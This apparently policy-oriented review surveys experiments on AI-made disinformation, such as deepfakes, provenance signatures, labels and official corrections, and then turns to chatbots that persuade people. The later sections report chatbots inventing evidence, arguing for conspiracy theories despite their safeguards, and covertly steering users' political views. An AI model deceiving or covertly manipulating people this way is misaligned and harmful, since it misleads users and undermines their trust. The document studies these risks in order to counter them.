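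Covert use is riskier. In autumn 2025, the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats, reported that an Israeli-backed campaign had spread AI-made videos urging Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Half a year later, Israel's prime minister was trying to prove that a video of himself in a café was real. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli comments that "the risk cuts both ways". Most people who doubted the café video had probably never heard of the campaign, but those who had heard of it had some reason for suspicion.

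A government that has spread fakes gives people a reason to doubt its real footage, including footage that could save lives. Falsely calling real evidence fake is similarly risky, as the Chinese experiment with a false denial suggests.

### What a signature on a file can prove

Provenance data is meant to solve part of this problem by showing who published a file and whether anyone has altered it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

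1. A camera, an editing program or an agency's publishing system attaches a record to the file, stating for instance who made it, when and with what tool.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents of the file. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different string.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. A certificate from a recognised authority links the matching public key to the publisher's name.
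4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check the signature. If both match, the file comes from the holder of that key and nobody has changed it since.

When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, it adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so a viewer can trace the changes. Platforms can also use these records to label AI-made images, although how the labels affect belief is a separate question.

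A missing provenance record doesn't show whether an image or video is authentic. Someone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, platforms may strip it when they compress a video, and most authentic footage never had one. A missing signature on material attributed to an agency would be a warning sign only if the agency signed everything it published and the public knew that, and then only to people who checked.

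Digital signatures would have helped more in some of the three cases than in others. Viewers could have seen that the Zelensky video lacked the president's signature, but the message on the news ticker was plain text in a broadcast, with no file to check. The fake screenshot from Netanyahu's office would have been easier to expose if readers had expected a link to a signed statement. In the Pentagon case, a signature could have authenticated the denial but not shown that the original picture was false.

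Provenance data can reassure people who doubt that a message is official, but it offers much less to people who distrust the officials. It would have helped least with the café video, because the doubters already accepted that Netanyahu's office had published it and thought the office was lying. A signature from the camera would be better evidence, because it would show that a physical device had recorded the scene at a certain time. Determined sceptics could still reply that a state with capable intelligence services had tampered with the camera or pointed it at a screen.

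### A plan for signed emergency messages

*AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo by Oh, Kolla and other undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposes using such signatures in American emergencies. Federal and state agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would sign every emergency message. Social media platforms would recognise the signature, show a badge and give the message priority in the feeds of people in the affected area. The arrangement would apply only during a formally declared emergency, and a public report on how far the messages had reached would follow.

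This plan addresses reach, which most correction experiments ignore, without asking platforms to delete anyone's posts. The legal argument for it is less solid than Oh and colleagues suggest in the memo. They write that a March 2026 decision in *Missouri v. Biden* ruled out even indirect government pressure on platforms to control speech, but the Justice Department announcement in their references describes a settlement. They also admit that platforms may refuse to take part voluntarily, and suggest that Congress could compel them by temporarily changing communications law.

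The badge is the weakest part, because any badge depends on the platform continuing to award it honestly, and readers are unlikely to examine the cryptography underneath. Twitter's blue check mark once meant that the company had verified who was speaking. After the company began selling it, the mark made the fake Bloomberg account look trustworthy.

The memo also recommends that the Department of Homeland Security identify the most likely falsehoods for each of 16 sectors, such as a false report of a dam failure during a flood, and update its plans every year. This preparation would allow an agency to issue a specific warning, as Ukraine did. The memo further recommends that the government pay for tools that help local emergency managers notice sudden surges of coordinated posts. The team doesn't want these tools to judge whether individual images are fake, because current detectors are too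 unreliable. The mixed results on Netanyahu's videos support that choice.

Oh and colleagues also recognise that a politician could use an authenticated channel to spread falsehoods. They would therefore give signing authority only to emergency management and public health agencies, not directly to elected officials. But an appointed health secretary ordered the CDC to rewrite its web page on vaccines and autism. Under this plan the CDC, as a public health agency, could have validly signed that page.

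## Corrections tested on AI-written articles and AI-made images

A digital signature can show that a ministry published a denial, but it doesn't counter a false article or picture that somebody else published, so an agency still has to rebut the content. Several teams have tested warnings, labels and corrections on AI-generated material, but none had a government body deliver the correction.

### One article with two bylines

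For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Emily Spearing and her colleagues had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose the subject because most people have heard of it but few know it in detail. They edited the text, as a propagandist might.

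The first experiment had 603 American adult participants. Some read the article credited to ChatGPT, and others read it credited to an invented author, Alex Kennedy. A control group read about a retiring radio host. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that lower taxes on companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society.

The article raised agreement under either byline, and the byline made no significant difference in this experiment or the second. This gives some support to the assumption that a false claim works much the same way whoever wrote it, but only to part of it, because both groups read the same text. The result shows that readers don't discount an article for coming from an AI, but not whether AI writes more persuasive articles than people do.

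The team also tried to weaken the article's influence. After reading it, one group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The disclaimer had no detectable effect. Another group first read a 174-word warning that AI systems reflect biases in their training data and sometimes invent things. The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated text, but the article influenced them as much as it did people who had read no warning. Readers can evidently be wary of ChatGPT and still find its argument about taxes convincing, especially if they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it.

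### Correcting the content

For the second experiment, with 620 people, the team had ChatGPT fabricate evidence. One claim was that innovation and patent filings rose 30% after tax cuts, a finding supposedly presented by a non-existent professor at a non-existent conference. In a pilot, 59 people rated 20 such claims, and the team put the seven most persuasive in the article.

This time some readers also got a correction after the article. The 77-word correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Others got a longer warning about AI before the article, or both messages.

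The table shows how much the article still influenced readers in each case, compared with a control group that read only three neutral sentences about economics. The figures are Cohen's d, converted from the published test statistics assuming groups of equal size.

| What people read besides the ChatGPT article | Article's remaining influence (d) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Warning about AI beforehand | 0.60 |
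| Correction afterwards | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 (not significant) |

The correction reduced the article's influence by d = 0.36, or roughly two fifths. The warning's effect (d = 0.25) was not quite significant, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The team concludes that combining the correction and the warning eliminated the article's influence. That is a little too strong, since the remaining influence (d = 0.20) could be a small real effect or nothing.

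The correction was vague and didn't say that the professor and the conference were invented, which may be why it had less effect than corrections in many earlier experiments. An agency that rebuts a fabricated claim point by point could well do better. But people answered about a minute after reading, when a correction's effect should be near its strongest. The statements they rated were also more opinions about economic policy than facts, and the correction argued against that policy as well as the evidence.

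An agency that has to choose should probably explain what is wrong with a particular claim rather than give general advice that AI makes mistakes. The general advice seems to help mostly when added to a specific correction.

### Warnings about fake videos

Discrediting the source has been less useful with video. In their hit-and-run experiment, Spearing and colleagues gave the AI-made witness either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to find the Indian-accented witness less credible and the deepfake warning to work better in that version. The warning worked equally well with both accents. Viewers thought the politician guiltier when the witness had an Indian accent, possibly because flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

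General warnings can also make people doubt authentic videos. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this by making an authentic version of their video. An actor played a local official who admits taking a bribe, and face-swapping software produced the deepfake. Viewers rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. The average was 0.62 with a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, and 0.73 with a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder also lowered the average rating among people who saw the authentic confession, from 2.18 to 1.49.

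The groups had only about 40 people each, so these figures are rough. The warned viewers' remaining suspicion is hard to interpret because the official was fictional, and some may have assumed that the story needed a guilty man. Still, the reminder lowered the rating for the real confession about half as much as for the fake one, a considerable drawback for an agency that publishes authentic video.

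### Labels on false pictures

Governments increasingly require platforms to label AI-made images. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested whether the label's source matters. In April 2025 they showed 1,018 Dutch adults a social media post containing one of ten pictures made with Grok. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, for instance by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five showed invented scenes about immigration, such as refugees pitching tents in a public park.

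A control group saw the post without a label. Everyone else saw it with a label stating that the photo was made with AI and that the claim was misleading. The label attributed this finding to an AI system, to independent fact-checkers or to a community note from other users. People then rated the photo's credibility and their belief in the claim from 1 to 7.

| Label | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the claim |
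|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI system | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The four groups did not differ significantly on either measure, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels are ineffective overall. But in their table, every label moved both ratings in the right direction, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the published averages and spreads imply that the labelled posts combined would differ significantly from the unlabelled ones. The labels probably had a real but small effect, around d = 0.16 for belief. Belief was also low to begin with, so there was little to correct.

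Community notes did better on immigration, where they cut belief in the claim from 3.31 to 2.56 (d = 0.37). They lowered the credibility of the immigration pictures most among people with strong anti-immigration views and people with little trust in fact-checkers. No label stood out on climate change. The result appeared for only one of two topics, after many comparisons, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. But the people whose views of the pictures changed most are those an official body finds hardest to reach, and an agency could help the people who write such notes by publishing evidence they can link to.

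### Realistic pictures and false headlines

A picture can make a false headline more convincing. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 40 headlines about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. Half were true and paired with real photographs, and the rest were false and paired with AI-made images. Participants were poor at telling them apart, rating their belief in the true headlines at an average of 4.81 out of 10 and in the false ones at 4.14.

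People believed a false headline more when they rated its image as more realistic, by about 0.36 points for each extra point of realism. They also believed it more when they thought the image was strong evidence for it. The researchers measured each person's impression of the images and did not assign realism at random, so the study does not establish that realistic images cause belief, as its title suggests they do. Someone who finds a story plausible may also find its picture realistic.

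Participants then saw each headline again, labeled true or false. Average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and fell about as far for headlines with convincing images as for the rest. This suggests that better image generators won't necessarily make corrections weaker. The size of the drop is less informative, because participants were asked to judge the headlines immediately after reading the labels, based on what they had just learned, and there was no uncorrected group for comparison. The headlines also avoided politics and health, where people have more reason to resist correction.

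Looking closely at the pictures may also help a little. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first judging the images, believed the false ones slightly more (4.41) and the true ones about the same. Unlike a general warning, the exercise does not seem to have reduced belief in the true stories.

### A fake that harms people who don't believe it

Most of these experiments measured belief in a claim, but a politician in a deepfake may care more about what viewers think of them afterwards. Michael Hameleers, who also ran the Timmermans video experiment, and three colleagues followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021 for *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) describes the design and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations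 even when viewers realize they are fake*.

The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than authentic speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since their opponents already thought badly of them.

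Reading a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video made the footage still less believable to participants but didn't repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded by itself by the end of the week, although watching the video twice had increased it among Americans.

Correction worked better in another experiment, with 2,085 participants. Fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal did considerable damage, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced or removed it. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two studies used different videos and fact-checks. Perhaps it is easier to clear someone of a particular accusation, such as taking a bribe, than to erase the unpleasant impression of a politician ranting.

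Singapore's ministry decided not to correct the AI-made videos about the prime minister, partly because it expected people to recognise the stories as invented. The Pelosi and Buma results weaken that argument, because viewers largely saw through those videos and still thought less of the people in them. The effect faded within a week, which supports the ministry's decision, at least for a single video. But opinion has no time to recover if a channel posts a new video every day.

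### When the falsehood is about the corrector

An agency has a harder task when the falsehood concerns the government itself. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, made AI images of a collapsed bridge, one set in Detroit and one in western Singapore, and presented them as social media posts. In June 2023 they showed the local version to some of their 303 American and 310 Singaporean participants, while the control group saw nothing. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

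In the United States, distrust averaged 3.48 among people who saw the picture and 3.19 in the control group (d = 0.24, p = 0.04). In Singapore, the averages were nearly equal (2.46 and 2.51). Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because Singaporeans trust their government more and live in a small country, where many would know that no bridge had fallen. However, the effects in the two countries are not clearly different statistically.

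The American result comes from one question and is barely statistically significant. Since the control group saw no post, any bad news about public works, true or false, might have had the same effect. Among the Americans who saw the picture, those with more education expressed less distrust, but distrust did not vary with scores on a reasoning test.

Nobody in this experiment read a correction. If the transport department had posted a photograph of the intact bridge, most people would presumably have stopped believing in the collapse, but they might not have regained their trust in the government. Official rebuttals in China often reduced belief in a rumour without restoring trust, and the fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma videos had a similar result.

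The lost trust then weakens the next correction. In the invented example used earlier to explain the model of debunking, one denial lowered a believer's confidence in a claim by 37 points if they were 90% sure that the agency was honest, but by only 13 points if they were 50% sure. A falsehood that lowered people's trust from 90% to 50% would therefore remove about two thirds of the agency's influence on them, even on other subjects. A single picture of a bridge would do far less damage, so the danger comes from a steady supply of falsehoods, which AI makes cheap to produce.

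Some accusations, such as those about a minister's motives, are also impossible for the public to check. An AI-made recording in which a health minister admits to suppressing data on side effects would be much harder to disprove than a false claim about a bridge, which anyone can go and look at.

Propagandists have good reason to discredit whoever corrects them. In Ecker, Prike and colleagues' *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), people relied less on false information after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. The researchers used this tactic against misinformation, but it should also work against accurate information. The best reply probably comes from someone the attack doesn't accuse, such as a local newspaper that sends a photographer to the bridge.

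### Do fakes send people to sources they trust?

Fakes that make people suspicious of everything might lead them to stop looking for reliable information, or to value reliable sources more. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, all but about 1,000 of them subscribers, took a short quiz on the newspaper's website or through an email. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The control group had to say in which countries real photographs had been taken. The AI quiz was meant to show people how easily they could be fooled, and they got only 28% of answers right, compared with 88% in the control group.

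Concern about misinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, as intended, and trust in news fell slightly, including trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The 2025 paper estimated the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, and an updated analysis by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) at about 0.05.

Yet among the roughly 6,000 participants whose reading the team could track, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's website than the control group over the next three days. The difference was no longer statistically clear from the sixth day. After five months, the share who were still subscribers was just over one percentage point higher among quiz takers than in the control group. That means about a third fewer cancellations, but with some 3,000 people in each group, it amounts to fewer than 40 readers.

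The team explains this with a simple model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper declines less than the others because it can check its pictures. Readers trust the newspaper less than before but have more reason to read it, because the alternatives have declined more.

The lasting effect on subscriptions is surprising for a quiz that took about four minutes. A lasting change of attitude probably doesn't explain it, because the team found no effect on concern or trust when it surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026. People who came back more often in the first days may have got into the habit of reading. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which had a commercial interest in the result.

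How well this applies to a government depends mostly on how much people already trust it. Readers in the control group rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.9 out of 3 on average, while fewer than half of Americans trust the CDC on vaccines. In the team's model, only a sufficiently trustworthy source gains when fakes become widespread. An agency that many people already doubt could lose trust without gaining visitors.

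The extra visits also came from people who already read the paper heavily, while the lightest readers in the sample did not change their habits. A health ministry that tells the public how convincing fakes have become might therefore get more visits from people who already consult its website, but few from the people in WhatsApp groups whom it most wants to reach. A government is also often the subject of the falsehoods people want to check, whereas a newspaper usually is not.

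The result probably applies best to practical information that only an agency can give with authority, such as polling hours or evacuation routes. Someone who sees a fake notice that the polls have closed has nowhere better to check than the election office, even if they have a low opinion of the government. But the experiment measured visits and subscriptions and did not test whether returning readers were better at rejecting false stories.

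## Chatbots that argue for false claims

A chatbot can reply to a doubtful reader, unlike the fake articles and pictures in those experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Reading a 200-word persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved British participants' opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and discussing an issue with GPT-4o moved other participants' opinions by about 9 points. With a later model, GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 10.5.

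Most official corrections are short fixed texts like the 200-word message. If the same gap holds for false claims, a chatbot that argues for a falsehood would be 40 to 50% more persuasive than an equally well-written page.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

That comparison was a small part of three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. Over about five months, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for one of 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

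The falsehoods were in the arguments. Most of the positions the chatbots argued for were opinions about policy, so a shift towards them is not a misperception. The team had an AI model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

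Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%. In the method that worked, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change opinions, and at every turn it chose the most promising of at least 12 candidates. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a propagandist doesn't need a large company's product or have to get past its safeguards against harmful or deceptive answers. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same method.

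Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Some methods that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added an average of 0.4 points and never more than one.

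Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the set-ups they tested. Across the eight kinds of instruction they tried, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, somewhat more than the share of the COVID-19 corrections' effect that remained after five weeks in the American panel.

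### Six or seven false claims at a time

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, training, instructions and personalisation. The table compares that combination with the average of everything they tested.

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
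| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The last row is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were false, which for the most persuasive chatbot is 30% of 22.5, or 6.75. Somebody who talks to that chatbot for a few minutes therefore hears six or seven false claims, compared with about one from the average set-up.

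An official correction usually answers a single claim. The WHO's graphic dealt with hot baths, and Taiwan's foreign ministry dealt with the lease of one island. An agency would need six or seven such corrections for one chatbot conversation, and the next user may hear different claims. The agency also normally doesn't know what the chatbot said, because the conversation is private.

Correcting every false claim might still not undo much of the persuasion. If each claim is worth 0.3 points and a correction cancels it completely, correcting one claim would remove 0.3 of the 15.9 points, and correcting all the false ones would remove about two. This estimate is crude because the 0.3 is an association, not a measured effect of single claims. Someone who learns that a chatbot gave them false information may also discount everything else it told them. But about 16 of the 22 claims were accurate,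 and a one-sided selection of accurate claims can be very persuasive on its own.

The false claims do not seem to be why these chatbots were persuasive. After allowing for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of filling a conversation with factual claims. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

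This is only partly reassuring. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a chatbot can persuade just as well without keeping to the truth, and people apparently can't tell. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

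### The same conspiracy theory, argued both ways

Opinions on housing policy are quite different from the beliefs that agencies try to correct. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on false beliefs with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour. The researchers kept only people who rated their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for the theory or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

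The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. These effects did not differ significantly in size, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. It did seem to produce more of the largest changes, since 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

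People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose more, too. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the chatbot arguing for one was agreeing with them. An agency that issues a correction has to contradict people, so it may seem less friendly.

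Every group discussed the theory, so for comparison the researchers relied on earlier experiments in which people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. All the participants were undecided, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could convert firm sceptics.

### Safeguards and an instruction to be accurate

The second experiment used OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o at the time, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the chatbot's supporting claims that were clearly false when it argued for the theory.

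| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary version, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The safeguards made almost no difference. The ordinary model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards did.

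Instructing the model to be accurate cut the harm by roughly two thirds and left its debunking nearly as effective as before. The harm fell partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version.

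The chatbot could raise belief in the theory largely with true statements. A chatbot can mention only the suspicious facts or leave out the context that explains them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. As with the accurate headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination, an agency has no single false statement to rebut.

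Whoever runs a chatbot chooses its instructions. A company that wants to avoid spreading falsehoods by accident can tell its chatbot to be accurate, but a propagandist won't. Costello and colleagues present the accuracy instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against someone determined to misuse a chatbot.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models that had their makers' normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Three of them were at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, and 41% of its supporting claims were false. The figures were 20.9 points and 82% for xAI's Grok 4, and 16.1 points and 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude had the largest effect with the smallest share of false claims, which is further evidence that the chatbots' persuasiveness does not come from falsehood.

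OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that usually won't argue for a false claim when told to. The other three companies had not done so, but newer models have since replaced all four, so the result is weak evidence of which products are safest now.

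### What people would repeat

An agency that monitors social media will see a falsehood only if people post it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it.

After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After the chatbot argued for the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither change was quite significant. There was no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

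The posts were imaginary, but the result is encouraging for limiting the spread of falsehoods. It is also awkward for an agency, because rumour monitoring won't detect someone who comes to half-believe a claim in a private conversation and keeps quiet about it.

### The conversation that reversed the effect

The researchers could not ethically leave people with a false belief, so they corrected everyone whom a chatbot had tried to convince of a theory. These participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut every false claim in it.

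In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident at the start that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, 99% confident after the first conversation and 10% confident after the correction.

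So people will give up a belief that a chatbot has just created when somebody explains what was wrong with it. This happened even though the first conversation was persuasive and most participants had liked it. But almost everything about the correction was more favourable than an agency could hope for.

The correction came within minutes and answered the specific claims each participant had heard, which was possible only because the corrector had the transcript. Participants were paid and had to go through the correction before they could finish. A health ministry, by contrast, learns of a falsehood days later, if at all, writes one page for everybody, and waits for people to visit it.

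No government agency was involved either. One chatbot corrected another, so distrust of the government could not weaken the correction, and the experiment can't show how a ministry's name would have changed its effect. Participants had also just read that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Some may have lowered their ratings because that was plainly the expected answer, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments.

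The correction also looks more effective when measured against people's starting level than against people who never heard the false case. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they began, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction ended 5.8 below. In the second experiment the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. People who had first heard the false case therefore remained about 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe it than people who never had. Some of that gap may not be due to the falsehood, because one conversation rebutted particular claims and the other argued against the theory as a whole. But the gap closely resembles the continued influence that psychologists find after ordinary retractions.

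Finally, nobody measured these beliefs again later. The effects of the persuasion and the correction would both fade, and if the correction wore off faster, some of the false belief could return.

### Newer models against advertisements and experts

An agency's own messengers may not argue better than a chatbot. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with the campaign advertisements that Americans already see. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement, a figure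 taken from an earlier study.

A conversation in which the chatbot writes 600 words takes longer than a short video, so the comparison involves unequal amounts of exposure. It is probably still a fair comparison of what people would encounter, and most official campaigns rely on short videos.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether facts are what persuade people. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. The instruction that worked best in the British experiments may not work for every model.

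The contest between AI systems and expert humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the experts exchanged typed messages with members of the public who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

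The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them, and let them see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap shrank to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to the debaters' reply length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

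An agency therefore can't close the gap by having its best press officers answer people one at a time in writing. The experiments didn't test spoken or face-to-face conversations, or conversations with someone the listener already trusts, such as their own doctor. Those may be different. Agencies can also use their own chatbots.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their minds without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign petitions, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in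 the second.

Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). The instruction to use information was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still increased signatures by 16.2 points. The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while its effect on actions was mostly among people who already had.

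If false claims work the same way, a chatbot that argues against a vaccine might do more damage by getting people who already have doubts to cancel an appointment than by converting people who trust vaccines. Correcting the false claims would then leave much of the problem unaddressed. This is a guess, because refusing a vaccine is a much more consequential decision than signing a petition, and the petitions did not depend on falsehoods. But it fits the COVID-19 experiments, in which corrections changed beliefs and had no detectable effect on willingness to get vaccinated.

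Donations followed a similar pattern. In the contest with expert humans, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with an extra 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects had shrunk by September 2026, when the team contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of hearing a falsehood once from a chatbot may therefore mostly wear off without any help from an agency, unless the person hears it again.

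### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Sceptics argue that this leaves out the hardest part of persuasion, getting anyone to listen. The best test so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot for eight weeks. At the end, users in one of these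 two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with the lower end of the estimate's range at about zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation.

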